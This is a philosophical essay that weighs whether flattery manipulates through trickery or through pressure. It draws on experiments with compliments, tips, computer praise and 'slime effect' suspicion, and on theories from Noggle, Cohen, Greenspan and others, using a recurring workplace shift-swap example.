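Liking can increase without any increase in help. *Need help?*, a post on the Leiden Psychology Blog, describes an experiment in which participants solved a Sudoku and some were then complimented on their performance, others on their appearance. The experimenter then dropped some pens and waited. People praised for their performance liked the experimenter more than people who had received no compliment, but they picked up fewer pens. Those praised for their appearance fell in between on helping. These findings were preliminary, and the post gives no figures.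 The experimenter also never asked for help. Perhaps a compliment makes a direct request harder to refuse but has no effect when nobody asks.

Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of dozens of studies found that ingratiation made targets like the ingratiator more, but had a smaller effect on how well they rated the ingratiator's performance. Praising the target worked better than other tactics, such as self-promotion. This is good evidence that flattery produces warmth, but little evidence about whether it makes people do what the flatterer asks, since neither liking nor a performance rating measures that.

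Gordon also found that ingratiation was less effective when aimed at a superior than at an equal or a subordinate. Suspicion could explain this, since a boss has obvious reasons to wonder why an employee is flattering her. A pressure theorist could add that a boss has little to fear from refusing. But a subordinate whose manager praises him before asking for a favour may worry about how she will take a refusal, which puts him in much the same position as the doctor's patient.

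### Bribes, tips and praise

Eylon and Heyd's comparison of flattery with bribery seems especially apt if flattery works by making people feel obliged to give something back. The two still differ, because a briber appeals to material self-interest and a flatterer to vanity. Sarkar describes a brain-imaging experiment with 19 people in which compliments and money activated the same area, the striatum. This fits the idea that both are pleasant to receive, but it does not show that either makes people feel indebted.

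An official who takes a bribe and does nothing has broken a bargain, and the briber may make trouble for him, but Dana has made no bargain with Lee. If he refuses, she can hardly complain that she praised his report, because that would reveal why she praised it. She can't enforce any obligation, so it affects Lee only as much as he feels it. To that extent flattery puts less pressure on him than a bribe would, though he also had no chance to decline it, as he could have declined a bribe.

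Unlike a briber's gold coins, praise can also lose its value once the target understands why he received it, and the debt may shrink too. If Lee feels indebted because Dana generously read his report and told him what she thought, he owes her much less once he learns that she thought it was mediocre. In version A, then, the debt depends on a false belief, and Lee is uncomfortable refusing only because Dana has deceived him. A pressure theorist could reply that she has still given him a pleasant few minutes, and that people sometimes feel they should repay even that.

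The comparison with bribery also affects how much we should blame the target. Eylon and Heyd note that Israel's criminal code punishes accepting a bribe twice as severely as offering one. They think a powerful target who lets people flatter him can be more responsible than an ordinary one, partly because he is under less pressure. A manager who promotes an employee because he enjoys the employee's admiration is more like a bribed official than like the intimidated patient.

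*Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions* (Kirchler and Palan, 2017) compared praise and money in ordinary shops. Three experimenters each bought an ice cream cone from the same 36 salespeople in 13 McDonald's restaurants in Innsbruck and Munich. One just ordered the cone. Another ordered and added that the restaurant had the best ice cream in town. The third tipped in advance, by an average of 13 percent of the price, and made sure the salesperson noticed. They then weighed the cones outside.

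| How the customer ordered | Average weight of the cone | Average weight per euro spent |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | 106 g | 132 g |
| Order with a compliment | 117 g | 146 g |
| Order with a tip | 127 g | 140 g |

The tip produced the bigger cone, but the compliment was better value because it was free.

In a second experiment, Kirchler and Palan's experimenters made 801 purchases of durum doner, a wrap filled with meat from a spit, at 54 restaurants in Graz, Innsbruck and Munich. Each experimenter returned to the same salesperson on up to five consecutive days and behaved the same way each time. Those who paid a compliment got about 3 grams more than those who only ordered on the first day, and about 23 grams more on the fifth. Those who tipped got about 17 grams more on both days, but the extra food was worth less than the tip.

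Perhaps the compliments worked better over time because the salespeople came to believe them. A customer who says that this is the best doner in town and then returns four days in a row is quite convincing. The customers who tipped came back just as often but said nothing about the food. If the salespeople did come to believe the compliments, the growing effect supports a trickery account as well as one based on reciprocity, because the experimenters had chosen the words in advance and would have said them whatever the doner tasted like.

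The customers in these shops also never asked for a larger portion, so it is hard to see what the salespeople could have refused. Serving the usual amount would have disappointed nobody. Kirchler and Palan consider whether the salespeople gave more out of guilt, which people can feel when they fall short of what they think others expect. That would be pressure in the strict sense. They also consider whether the compliment made the salesperson feel closer to the customer, which would be warmth. They could not measure guilt, and they doubted that closeness explained much of the difference between the groups. Generosity to a pleasant customer seems at least as likely an explanation as fear of letting him down.

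### When returning a kindness is reasonable

Even if compliments make people feel obliged, they are not necessarily manipulative. People should generally return kindnesses, and someone who never felt obliged to would be a poor friend and colleague. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Requests* makes a similar point about compliance. People often find it hard to refuse someone in person, but most requests are reasonable, and those who help others tend to get help in return.

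Suppose that instead of mentioning the report, Dana had reminded Lee that she covered for him last month. He would feel obliged and find it uncomfortable to refuse, as she intended. Yet she would only be pointing out a good reason for him to take the shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that Irving may not be manipulating Tonya when he makes her feel guilty about planning something seriously immoral. Pressure in the strict sense is therefore not enough for manipulation, and anyone who thinks that pressure short of coercion is always manipulative needs a further condition. Kligman and Culver have one that excludes Dana's reminder, because she would still be trying to convince Lee in good faith.

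Flattery is harder to defend in this way because a compliment creates only a small debt, which people usually repay on the spot with thanks or a compliment of their own. *The surprising power of giving a compliment back* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes research suggesting that a return compliment generally builds more rapport than a simple thank you, even when people recognise that it may be partly strategic. If Lee had told Dana that her last presentation was very good too, they would have been even. An experimenter could test whether people feel this way by letting some targets return the compliment before they hear the request. If those targets agreed less often, that would be good evidence that the others had agreed because they felt obliged.

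If Lee feels that he owes Dana a whole weekend, his feeling is out of proportion to anything she has done for him. A trickery theorist would call that a faulty emotion and claim the case for her own side. But Lee might know perfectly well that he owes Dana nothing, and still find it unpleasant to say no. The unpleasantness would be real even if it were unreasonable, and he might take the shift to avoid it. (Noggle has argued that pressure works by leading people into akratic choices, which go against their own judgement of what is best.)

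People do sometimes reconsider what they owe. Shaw describes a 2001 experiment by Boster, Fediuk and Kotowski in which someone who had done participants a favour wanted them not to report cheating in an exam. The participants felt no obligation to keep quiet. The researchers suggested that an improper request may cancel the sense of obligation, or lead people to see the earlier favour as a bribe. Asking a colleague to swap shifts isn't improper, so Dana's request gives Lee no such reason to reconsider why she praised his report.

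## Does flattery still work when the target sees through it?

If Dana's praise can move Lee even though he knows she doesn't mean it, flattery can work without giving its target a false belief about his merits or about what the flatterer thinks of them. A trickery theorist would have to find some other fault in Lee's state of mind or accept the case as a counterexample. But if flattery usually fails once the target recognises it, Eylon and Heyd's comparison with lying looks right, because a lie that nobody believes achieves very little.

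People can see through flattery to different degrees. They may doubt that the praise is accurate, doubt that the speaker believes it, or work out what the speaker wants. Vonk's students may have doubted the accuracy of some compliments but still believed that their admirers meant them. A better test would use people who know that the praise is insincere, or at least that the speaker has something to gain.

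### A department store's compliments

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a leaflet for a new department store that complimented the reader's sense of style and described what the store sold. The great majority recognised the compliments as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

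In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had as long as they wanted. HKUST (2010) reports that the hurried group rated the leaflet far more favourably and thought the store was more sincere.

Chan and Sengupta explain the difference by supposing that each reader had two attitudes to the store. An explicit attitude is the opinion someone reaches on reflection and is prepared to defend. An implicit, or automatic, attitude is an immediate good or bad feeling that the person may not notice. The compliments made readers feel good, and some of that feeling carried over to the store. Readers who had time to think remembered that the store wanted their money and judged it less favourably, but they kept their first reaction alongside the corrected opinion. Gregg (2006) similarly concluded that automatic attitudes form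 quickly but are hard to change.

In a second experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and a coupon for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54 percent took the flattering store's coupon, about what one would expect if the compliments had made no difference. Among those who came back three days later to choose, 80 percent took it. Chan and Sengupta think the considered attitude had become harder to recall by then, so the automatic one determined the choice.

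These results are good evidence that recognising flattery does not permanently cancel its effect, but weaker evidence that flattery works on someone who is thinking about its insincerity. The hurried participants had little time to think about the store's motives, and those who waited three days may have forgotten them. The compliments seem to have gained the store almost nothing among people who had just read the leaflet and had time to think it over. These participants may also have liked the store as much as the others did but been reluctant to admit it, since people tend to be embarrassed when they realise that flattery has impressed them.

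A third study tested how durable the automatic attitude was. Participants learned that the store had drawbacks, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their automatic liking did not. However, people who had written about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet automatically liked the store less than people who had not. Writing about something they wanted to change in themselves had the opposite effect, as Scientific American reports. This fits Eylon and Heyd's remark that a person who can assess his own merits realistically is not desperate for praise from others. The results suggest that Dana would do better to approach Lee after a bad week than after a good one.

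The studies were small (one had 55 students, according to HKUST), and the store was fictional, so apart from the coupon choice the researchers could measure only opinions and intentions. But the artificial setting was useful because the leaflet exerted hardly any pressure. Nobody from the store was there, and no one would have been hurt or offended if a participant had taken the other coupon. Whatever moved the 80 percent was therefore much more like warmth than pressure.

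### Praise from a computer and from a coloured face

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested flattery from a computer, which could not take offence. The 41 participants worked on a task with the computer and received one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed was sincere, praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, or generic feedback. Compared with the people who received generic feedback, those who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance were in a better mood, said they had performed better, and thought more highly of both the interaction and the computer. Their responses were much like those of the people who believed the praise was sincere.

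Flattery seems to have worked here on people who were not fooled. But it is strange that they reported better performance, because they knew the praise was no evidence of how well they had done. If they believed what they reported, the trickery theorist can still find a fault, because they based their opinion of their work on praise they had reason to ignore. Alternatively, the praise may have cheered them up, and cheerful people may rate everything more generously, including themselves.

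The people in the second group also had no motive to see through. They knew that the praise was automatic, but the computer was not after anything, and Dana is. Chai, Li and Huang, in *Machine talk*, found across five studies that consumers were more receptive to flattery from service robots than from human staff, because they put the human flattery down to self-interest and saw no motive in the robots. People may therefore forgive empty praise more easily than self-interested praise, in which case the 1997 result makes flattery look more robust than it is between colleagues. (Nor does the use of a computer rule out a sense of debt, since people in another experiment gave more help to a computer that had helped them, as Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, reported. Recent experiments with chatbots, such as those of Cheng (2025), concern people's real quarrels.)

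Fujiwara and colleagues' 2023 experiment, *Sincere praise and flattery*, gave each participant both kinds of praise. Japanese students searched a grid of letters for a T among Ls, and after each attempt a coloured face appeared with a message. The sincere face displayed "Excellent! Nice" after a fast answer and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. The flattering face displayed "Excellent! Nice" after both, and the control face displayed a row of Xs. The students knew beforehand that the faces would give different types of feedback, and they had 90 practice trials to learn which was which.

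The 31 students in the analysis liked the sincere face better than the flattering one and were happier with it, even though it criticised them after slow answers. In brain scans, the right nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was more active during sincere praise than during flattery. This result should be treated with some caution, because neither kind of praise produced significantly more activity than the control in any of the five reward areas examined. The students' ratings are easier to interpret. Praise lost some of its appeal when they knew it did not depend on what they did, but they still preferred flattery to the control face's row of Xs.

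So praise seems to have some effect even when people don't believe it is honest, and more when they do. But the sincere face also gave the students useful information, which they may have valued as much as its honesty. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their flattery lacked the social motive of ordinary flattery. Nobody in the experiment wanted anything from the students, and the experiment measured how they felt rather than what they would do for someone.

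### When obvious flattery backfires

When people do suspect a motive, flattery can harm the flatterer. The best-known demonstration is *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), in which participants found a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and slimy. Pleasantness towards superiors was enough to make them suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasantness towards subordinates confirmed the suspicion. They were so ready to see this pattern that in one experiment they wrongly remembered or judged a person as nicer to superiors when there was no difference.

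Vonk also found that participants spotted people who "lick upward and kick downward" regardless of how much time they had to process what they read. This complicates the idea that a flatterer makes a warm first impression and suspicion comes only on reflection. But these participants were onlookers, so they had no pleasure from being flattered to weigh against their suspicion. Onlookers may also have their own reason to react badly. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who watch someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, which can worsen their first reaction even when they think the compliment is sincere.

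The more relevant evidence comes from people who receive the praise themselves. Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018), in *Poisoned Praise*, told students they would work with a partner, who did not exist. Some students would be the boss, with control over raffle money and bonus credits, while others would be the subordinate or an equal. The students wrote about how their personalities resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, then received praise for their essays, supposedly from the partner. The researchers asked them how much the praise reflected their own qualities and how much it reflected other causes, such as the partner's wish to be liked.

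In the first experiment, with 121 students in the analysis, bosses discounted the praise more than subordinates or equals did. The more they discounted it, the more they saw the partner as having bad traits, such as being fake. In the second, with 140 students, some partners sent a neutral comment instead. Bosses discounted neutral comments as well, but they thought worse of the partner than subordinates did only when the partner had praised them.

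The researchers say the praise backfired, which is a little stronger than their comparison allows. They compared bosses with subordinates who had received the same praise, so the flatterer may have gained less from a boss than from a subordinate but still more than she would have with a neutral comment. There is some evidence from other studies that flattery can leave the flatterer worse off. Kunstman and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Eastman in which superiors who saw an employee's behaviour as ingratiating rated the employee poorly and withheld rewards. Fujiwara and colleagues cite marketing research by Main and others in which flattery reduced customers' trust in the speaker and their willingness to buy.

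These findings contradict the department store experiments less directly than they might seem to. Kunstman and colleagues, like most researchers who find suspicion, asked people for their considered opinions, and Chan and Sengupta agree that these become less favourable when people see through flattery. A manager could decide on reflection that an employee is a toady and still feel slightly better disposed towards him three days later. Whether this helps the employee depends on whether she makes her decision carefully or quickly. It may also matter how much she stands to lose, since people lose almost nothing by choosing a coupon for the wrong store.

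### Liking someone against one's better judgement

Suppose Lee sees through Dana's praise but still likes her slightly more for it, and this helps her get her weekend off. On one reading, warmth influenced him rather than trickery, since he has no false belief about the report or about Dana. If he also found it awkward to refuse her, he was under some pressure as well.

The trickery theorist can reply that the liking is itself faulty, because it does not suit the situation. The readers of the leaflet had concluded that the store was insincere and wanted to sell them things, but they still felt well disposed towards it. They are like someone looking at an optical illusion who knows that two lines are the same length and still sees one as longer. He is not deceived, but he will cut a plank wrong if he has to do it by eye. Learning about the store's high prices and narrow range, which are strong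 reasons to think less of a clothes shop, did not change the readers' automatic liking either.

That last point is weaker than it seems. If Gregg is right that automatic attitudes are generally hard to change, liking earned by years of honest kindness would be just as slow to change after bad news. So the fault, if there is one, must lie in how the liking began, with praise that the target himself regards as worthless. But people also warm to each other for reasons they would not offer as evidence of merit, such as a good voice or a shared home town, and few would say they had been tricked in those cases.

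A better version of the reply appeals to the target's own verdict. If Lee would be annoyed to learn that Dana's transparent compliment had made him fonder of her, and would want to set that feeling aside when deciding about the shift, the feeling is faulty by his own standards. If he would shrug and say that she is good company even when she is flattering him, it is hard to see what mistake he has made. On this version, whether recognised flattery counts as trickery depends on the target rather than on what the flatterer did. For Noggle, Dana's intention also matters. A copywriter who hopes that readers will feel good about a shop need not think the feeling inappropriate, so by the speaker's standard he may not be manipulating anyone. Hanna's objective standard would still allow the charge of manipulation.

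The coupon results support the trickery theorist over someone who explains all recognised flattery by pressure, because a preference that appears three days later, in private, does not come from the discomfort of refusing. They do not support trickery over warmth, because both sides can agree that an automatic liking moved people and still disagree about whether anything was wrong with it. If only awkwardness moves Lee, as in version B, the reply does not apply to him.

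### The pleasure of being courted

Eylon and Heyd say instead that when recognised flattery pleases, it does so in one of two ways. The target may detect some honest admiration in it, perhaps for something other than what the flatterer mentioned. Or he may enjoy being the sort of person whom others flatter. They quote George Bernard Shaw: "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." A minister who listens to an obvious toady learns that people depend on him, and he may like knowing it. They add that the target may equally well be angry at the attempt or despise the flatterer.

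The target need not be mistaken in either of the pleasant cases. The minister is powerful, and the toady does need him. If the minister grants a favour because he enjoys this, he may be vain, but nobody has tricked him about his position. Eylon and Heyd point out that the flatterer is the one mistaken, since he believes his praise pleased the minister when only his dependence did. This answer is therefore odd for someone who thinks flattery is trickery. It treats recognised flattery as a different thing, with a different source of pleasure, to protect the claim that ordinary flattery deceives.

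Version B fits the answer reasonably well. Dana has taken the trouble to walk over and be nice to Lee, so she evidently values his goodwill. The leaflet fits badly, because a store that prints the same compliment for every passer-by has not singled anyone out or admired anyone's clothes. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville, whom Eylon and Heyd discuss, thought that people become less suspicious of praise as its audience widens, but the leaflet's readers were suspicious and their automatic liking survived. The computer in *Silicon sycophants* also fits badly, since it neither admired its users nor courted them.

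Eylon and Heyd could reply that flattery requires only a partial lack of awareness, a qualification they make at the outset. The hurried readers did rate the store as more sincere than the other readers did. Perhaps they half believed the leaflet and would have stopped believing it if they had had more time to think. The comparison with lying would then still hold for the store, but this explanation is harder to apply to people who knew that a computer's praise was unrelated to their work. It also makes the view hard to refute, because anyone who responds to flattery could be said to have believed a little of it.

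### Is manipulation hidden influence?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) write that "manipulation is hidden influence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Version B is as much of a problem for this definition as nagging is, because Lee knows what the praise is for and can feel the awkwardness that makes him say yes. If nothing else moves him, the influence is not hidden, and by this definition Dana has not manipulated him.

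A defender of the definition might accept this and say that Dana tried to manipulate Lee and failed. She meant him to take her praise as honest, but he didn't, and he took the shift out of politeness. Attempts at manipulation do fail, but this would be an odd failure, because the compliment got Dana exactly what she wanted. If Lee complained to a friend that Dana had manipulated him into working on Saturday, the friend probably wouldn't tell him he was wrong because he had noticed the flattery.

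The department store experiments offer the defender another reply. Someone can recognise a compliment as flattery without noticing its effect on him. If Lee agrees partly because of an automatic liking for Dana that he has not noticed, then part of the influence on him is hidden, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can count the case as manipulation. Two people in version B could then have identical conversations with Dana, and she would have manipulated the one who had warmed to her without realising it but not the one who was merely embarrassed.

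This revised definition is also too broad. People seldom know how far a colleague's good manners have affected their decisions, and they could not easily find out. Ordinary friendliness will often count as manipulation unless the definition also requires the speaker to intend the hidden effect. Alan Strudler's version is more cautious. He offers only a sufficient condition, that influence is manipulative if it has the desired effect solely because the target is unaware of how it works. The flattery in version A may well meet this condition. The flattery in version B does not if Lee acts out of awkwardness, though Strudler allows that it could be manipulative for some other reason.

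Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure her intentions and make them deniable. According to the encyclopedia entry, this definition is unlikely to cover nagging or peer pressure, since a teenager who nags for a new phone could hardly deny wanting one, and would not need to. But Whitfield's definition suits version B much better than the stricter one does. Lee knows what Dana is up to, but he cannot easily say so. If he said she was only being nice to get a free weekend, she could answer that she had simply liked the report, and he would be the rude one.

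## Can one theory of manipulation cover both trickery and pressure?

In version A of the shift example, Lee believes Dana's false praise, which fits the trickery account. In version B, he sees through the praise but finds it awkward to refuse her, which fits the pressure account better. Yet Dana does the same thing in both versions. If she manipulates him both times, it would be strange for her act to count as manipulation for two unrelated reasons. Some philosophers accept this and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Others look for something the two have in common, and a few have given up on defining manipulation.

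### Deception or a supposed weakness

Joel Rudinow chose "or" in 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he began by proposing that a manipulator tries to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. That made a separate mention of pressure unnecessary, so his final definition has only deception and playing on a weakness. (Noggle read the paper as being about manoeuvring people into situations where they have very few options.)

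In version A, Dana deceives Lee, so Rudinow would say that she tries to manipulate him. In version B, the answer depends on what she thinks of him. If she went to Lee because everyone in the office knows he can't refuse anyone who has been nice to him, she is playing on a weakness. If she would have tried the same thing on any colleague, she is relying on ordinary politeness, which is hardly a weakness. Lee could also have refused her with only a little discomfort, so he was able to resist.

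Rudinow defines attempted manipulation, so he could also say that in version B Dana attempted it by deception and failed. This doesn't explain how she got her weekend, and neither does the same reply when it's used to defend the hidden-influence definition.

Deception may also be too broad a category. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) imagines a passerby asking a grumpy man called Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has influenced the passerby by deceiving him, but Cohen doesn't think he has manipulated him. Smith only wants the man to leave him alone, and he doesn't need to know anything about how the man's mind works. Dana does need to know something about how Lee's mind works, because she praises the report expecting him to care about it.

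A more general complaint is that defining manipulation as trickery or pressure does not explain why the two share a name. They may have little in common, like the two different minerals called "jade". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends accepting that conclusion only reluctantly, after a serious search for something they share. Calling manipulation a blend does not help much by itself. Sapir Handelman described it as a "weird mixture" of persuasion, coercion and deception, but Cohen objects that this leaves open which mixtures count and how such different things could mix at all.

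### A foot in both categories

In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan wrote that cases of manipulation seem to have "a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. In one of her examples, which is close to flattery, a psychology class conditioned its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by looking approving only when he stood elsewhere. The students were in effect threatening to withdraw their attention if he went back. But he did not know they had planned this, and he would probably have cared much less about losing their approval if he had. He felt the pressure so strongly partly because he was mistaken about its source.

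Version A works in a similar way. If Lee refuses, he expects to disappoint a colleague who admires his work. Refusing would be much easier if he knew that she did not admire it and had come over to get rid of a shift. Greenspan counts the loss of an expected supply of good feeling as a kind of threat, and she doubts that "enticement" fits such cases, because the manipulator also activates a need. Lee was doing fine without Dana's admiration that morning, but he may not want to lose it now that he seems to have it.

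Lee knows about the plan in version B, so he shouldn't overestimate the threat. Greenspan thinks people can still have a complaint about manipulation when they know everything they need to know. A manipulator may show vanity or burst into tears, for example, so that anyone who withholds the expected response looks unsympathetic. She points out that such tactics often exploit traits the target is glad to have, such as politeness and sympathy. Rudinow would have to call Lee's politeness a weakness to say that Dana was playing on it, but Greenspan can accept that it is a virtue.

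In her view, the manipulator in each of these cases sets unfair terms for a social exchange, often by preventing anyone from discussing them. She describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to a worse one he might have assigned. His employees can see what he is doing, but they have to treat him as a benefactor. She also mentions flattering someone who can hand out benefits, a tactic that can depend on nobody clearly identifying what is going on. Lee is in much the same position as the employees. He knows that Dana wants his weekend in return for a compliment, but he has to act as if she had just happened to mention his report.

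The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Greenspan too strictly when it treats her view as "conjunctive", meaning that manipulation must contain both pressure and deception. That view has easy counterexamples, such as peer pressure from teenagers who say nothing false. But Greenspan herself describes manipulation without deception and says that she is not trying to give the conditions for manipulation. She is trying to explain what makes it wrong when it is wrong. Her account doesn't tell us how to distinguish manipulation from other unfair treatment, because an exchange can be unfair without involving manipulation, as when an employer openly pays too little.

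### Noggle's argument that both involve a mistake

Noggle's 1996 theory covered trickery but not pressure. He has since tried to unite the two, first in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and then in *Manipulation* (2025), a book about everyday tactics such as flattery, nagging and charm offensives. His unified theory, which he calls the Mistake Account, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Someone who falls for a trick has obviously made a mistake, such as believing something false, so Noggle mainly has to show that people who give in to manipulative pressure have made one too.

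Cohen sets out the argument with a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do something she would rather not do. He could offer her enough to make it her best option, or threaten her with something bad enough to make it her least bad option. If she then did it, she would be choosing correctly, and Irving would have bargained with her or coerced her. A manipulator offers or threatens less than this, so doing what he wants is still the worse choice for Tonya, and she makes a mistake if she does it. Noggle says the mistake is akrasia. Tonya overreacts to the pressure, and so does what is easiest at that moment instead of what she has most reason to do.

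For example, suppose that in version B Lee's free weekend is worth 10 points to him and an awkward refusal would lose him 3. He should refuse, because that leaves him 7 points better off than agreeing would. If he says yes, he gives up 10 points to save 3, which is the kind of mistake the argument requires.

Now suppose he has no plans, and the weekend is worth only 2 points to him. Refusing would still lose him 3 points, so he is right to say yes. But if Dana had asked without praising the report first, he could have refused without penalty and kept his 2 points. Her praise has left him worse off, even though he made the best choice he had.

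So Noggle's argument seems to have a gap. It works only if pressure too weak to coerce someone is also too weak to make giving in the better choice. That is false whenever the target doesn't much mind either way, and people who want a favour often look for someone like that. Noggle could say that Dana manipulates the busy Lee but not the idle one. But then he would have to say something similar about nagging, one of his own examples. A parent who buys a nagging child a cheap toy to get an hour of peace may have spent the money wisely, but few people would conclude that the child hadn't manipulated him.

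### Cohen's objections to the akrasia claim

Cohen makes a similar point with an example. A couple are discussing whether to go camping, and the parent who wants to go asks the children who would like to come. They cheer. The reluctant parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. He understands exactly what his partner has done and makes no mistake in giving in, but Cohen thinks this is a clear case of manipulation by pressure.

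He also imagines someone who keeps wavering between two options only because he finds final decisions hard, though everyone can see which one is better for him. A friend who fears he will miss his chance rushes and irritates him until he shouts that he will take the better one. The friend has pressured him into choosing what he had most reason to choose. Noggle could answer this example more easily than the camping trip, because many people would call the friend pushy rather than manipulative.

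Another objection is that disproportion is the wrong test for manipulation. Cohen argues that an offer of sex might seem manipulative where an equally strong offer of money would not. If so, the kind of incentive matters as well as how far someone overreacts to it.

Finally, Cohen doubts that giving in is always a mistake when it is not the best choice on paper. People who live among others need to be somewhat ready to give way, partly because someone else may have noticed something they missed but be unable to explain it at the moment. This is a good description of how sensible people treat advice from friends, but it applies less well to Lee in version B, who knows why Dana is being nice and has no reason to think she has noticed anything he hasn't.

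The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites these objections and leaves open whether the akrasia claim is convincing. The argument has continued in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, where Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies's *Manipulation: A Debate* announced an issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen each present a view and comment on the other's. Four other philosophers are due to comment in March 2027. Noggle could respond to the objections by putting less weight on akrasia, since he has suggested that his account could also be stated in terms of how well people track their reasons. That would not obviously help with the camping trip, because the reluctant parent seems to track his reasons very well.

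### Does Lee act against his own judgement?

Flattery would be a difficult test for Noggle even without these objections, because it is pleasant, and pleasant feelings can change what people want. Someone whose desires change may also change his mind about what is best, in which case he does not act akratically.

In version B, Lee might think he ought to refuse but agree anyway. That is akrasia, and Noggle describes it accurately. But Lee might instead decide that staying on easy terms with Dana is worth a weekend. If he is right, he has made no mistake, and Noggle cannot say that her pressure was manipulative.

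In another possible case, which may be common, Lee really does think for about a minute that he should take the shift, but by the time he gets home he can't see why. He did not act against his judgement, because it changed and then changed back. Noggle might find the mistake in whatever changed it, such as an exaggerated idea of how hurt Dana would be. But that would be a faulty mental state, so the case would count as trickery, even though Lee saw through the praise.

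Lee could regret his answer on Saturday morning in any of these cases, so his regret would not show which had occurred. By then he would be comparing a lost weekend with a discomfort he could no longer feel. To test the akrasia claim, a researcher would have to ask people, after the compliment and the request but before they answered, what they thought they should do. The experiments on compliments recorded whether people agreed to help, which does not show whether they agreed against their judgement.

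The little evidence there is suggests that flattery can change preferences. In Chan and Sengupta's study, the people who took the flattering store's coupon three days later seem simply to have preferred it, though out of warmth rather than the awkwardness of version B. Nothing in the results indicates that they thought the other coupon was better. Charm can work in the same way, because once Tonya wants to please Irving, she may think it best to do as he asks. To count this as manipulation, Noggle would have to show that her desire to please him is itself faulty. He would then face the trickery theorist's difficulty of explaining what is wrong with liking a pleasant person.

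Noggle's account therefore works well for version A but only for some ways of filling in version B. Even where it works for B, Lee does not make the mistake Dana intended. She was trying to make him believe something false about his report, whereas his mistake, if he made one, was agreeing against his better judgement. In the 2020 paper, Noggle defined manipulation as an *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. On that definition, Dana attempts manipulation in both versions, but in B she gets her weekend by luck.

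### Theories about the manipulator

Since versions A and B differ only in how Lee responds, a theory based only on Dana would apply equally to both. Marcia Baron proposed something of this kind in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess: trying too hard to influence others, or doing so in the wrong ways or for the wrong ends. Someone with the opposite vice would not speak up even to stop a drunk guest from driving home.

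This explains why our opinion of Dana may not depend much on whether Lee believed her. But people can go too far in influencing others without manipulating them, for example by coercing them or by continuing to offer good arguments after being asked to stop. It is also unclear whether one compliment before a request is excessive. If Dana did this every time she wanted something, Baron's description would fit her much better, but it would then be a judgement about her character and wouldn't explain what made this particular compliment manipulative.

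### Operating someone like a machine

In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen (2025) thinks all these difficulties arise because manipulation has no strict definition. Felicia Ackerman argued something similar in 1995. She listed features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and held that none of them is necessary or sufficient for it. Cohen likewise treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Cases resemble each other in overlapping ways, and the more of the relevant features a case has, the closer it is to a typical example.

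He gives ten criteria:

- the kind of intention the influencer has
- how intense that intention is
- whether she gets into the target's head
- whether she exploits a psychological vulnerability
- whether she bypasses or subverts the target's rational control
- how far the influence is not transparent
- its effect on the target
- whether she exercises it for her own sake
- whether she makes the target a pawn in a larger plan
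- how little people would expect such influence in the situation

A metaphor connects the items on the list. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen argues that when we see something as manipulation, we see one person operating another as if he were a machine. This explains his verdict on grumpy Smith, who lies to the passerby to get rid of him but doesn't try to operate him.

Version A has most of the features. Dana works out what will please Lee, hides what she thinks of his report, and gets him to give up a weekend for her benefit. Version B has fewer, because Lee can see what she is doing, but she still acts for herself, uses his dislike of awkwardness, and gets a result he didn't want. So on Cohen's view, A is a clear case of manipulation and B a less typical one. Both are milder than they would be if Dana had spent a month cultivating him, because her plan is fairly modest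 and people half expect a colleague to be pleasant before asking for something.

This approach can treat B as a borderline case, which is an advantage because most people would probably hesitate over it too. The disadvantage is that Cohen offers no formula for weighing the features against each other. He holds that we perceive which combinations amount to manipulation, much as we recognise a family resemblance. If Lee feels that Dana manipulated him and she sincerely feels that she was only being friendly, they can go through the ten criteria together and still disagree. Even if they agreed that she manipulated him, that alone would not show that she did anything wrong, because Cohen denies in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is wrong as such.

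### Two tactics, or one with connected parts?

Even if no theory unites trickery and pressure in general, they may be more closely connected in flattery than in other tactics, such as favours. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one of Irving's tactics was to do Tonya a small favour before making his request, so that she would feel obliged. He doesn't need to deceive her to do this. If he drives her to the airport, she gets there whatever his reasons, and she may feel that she owes him something even if she guesses what they were.

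Dana's praise is different. In version A, Lee's debt depends on his false belief about her opinion, so the same deception produces both the belief and the pressure.

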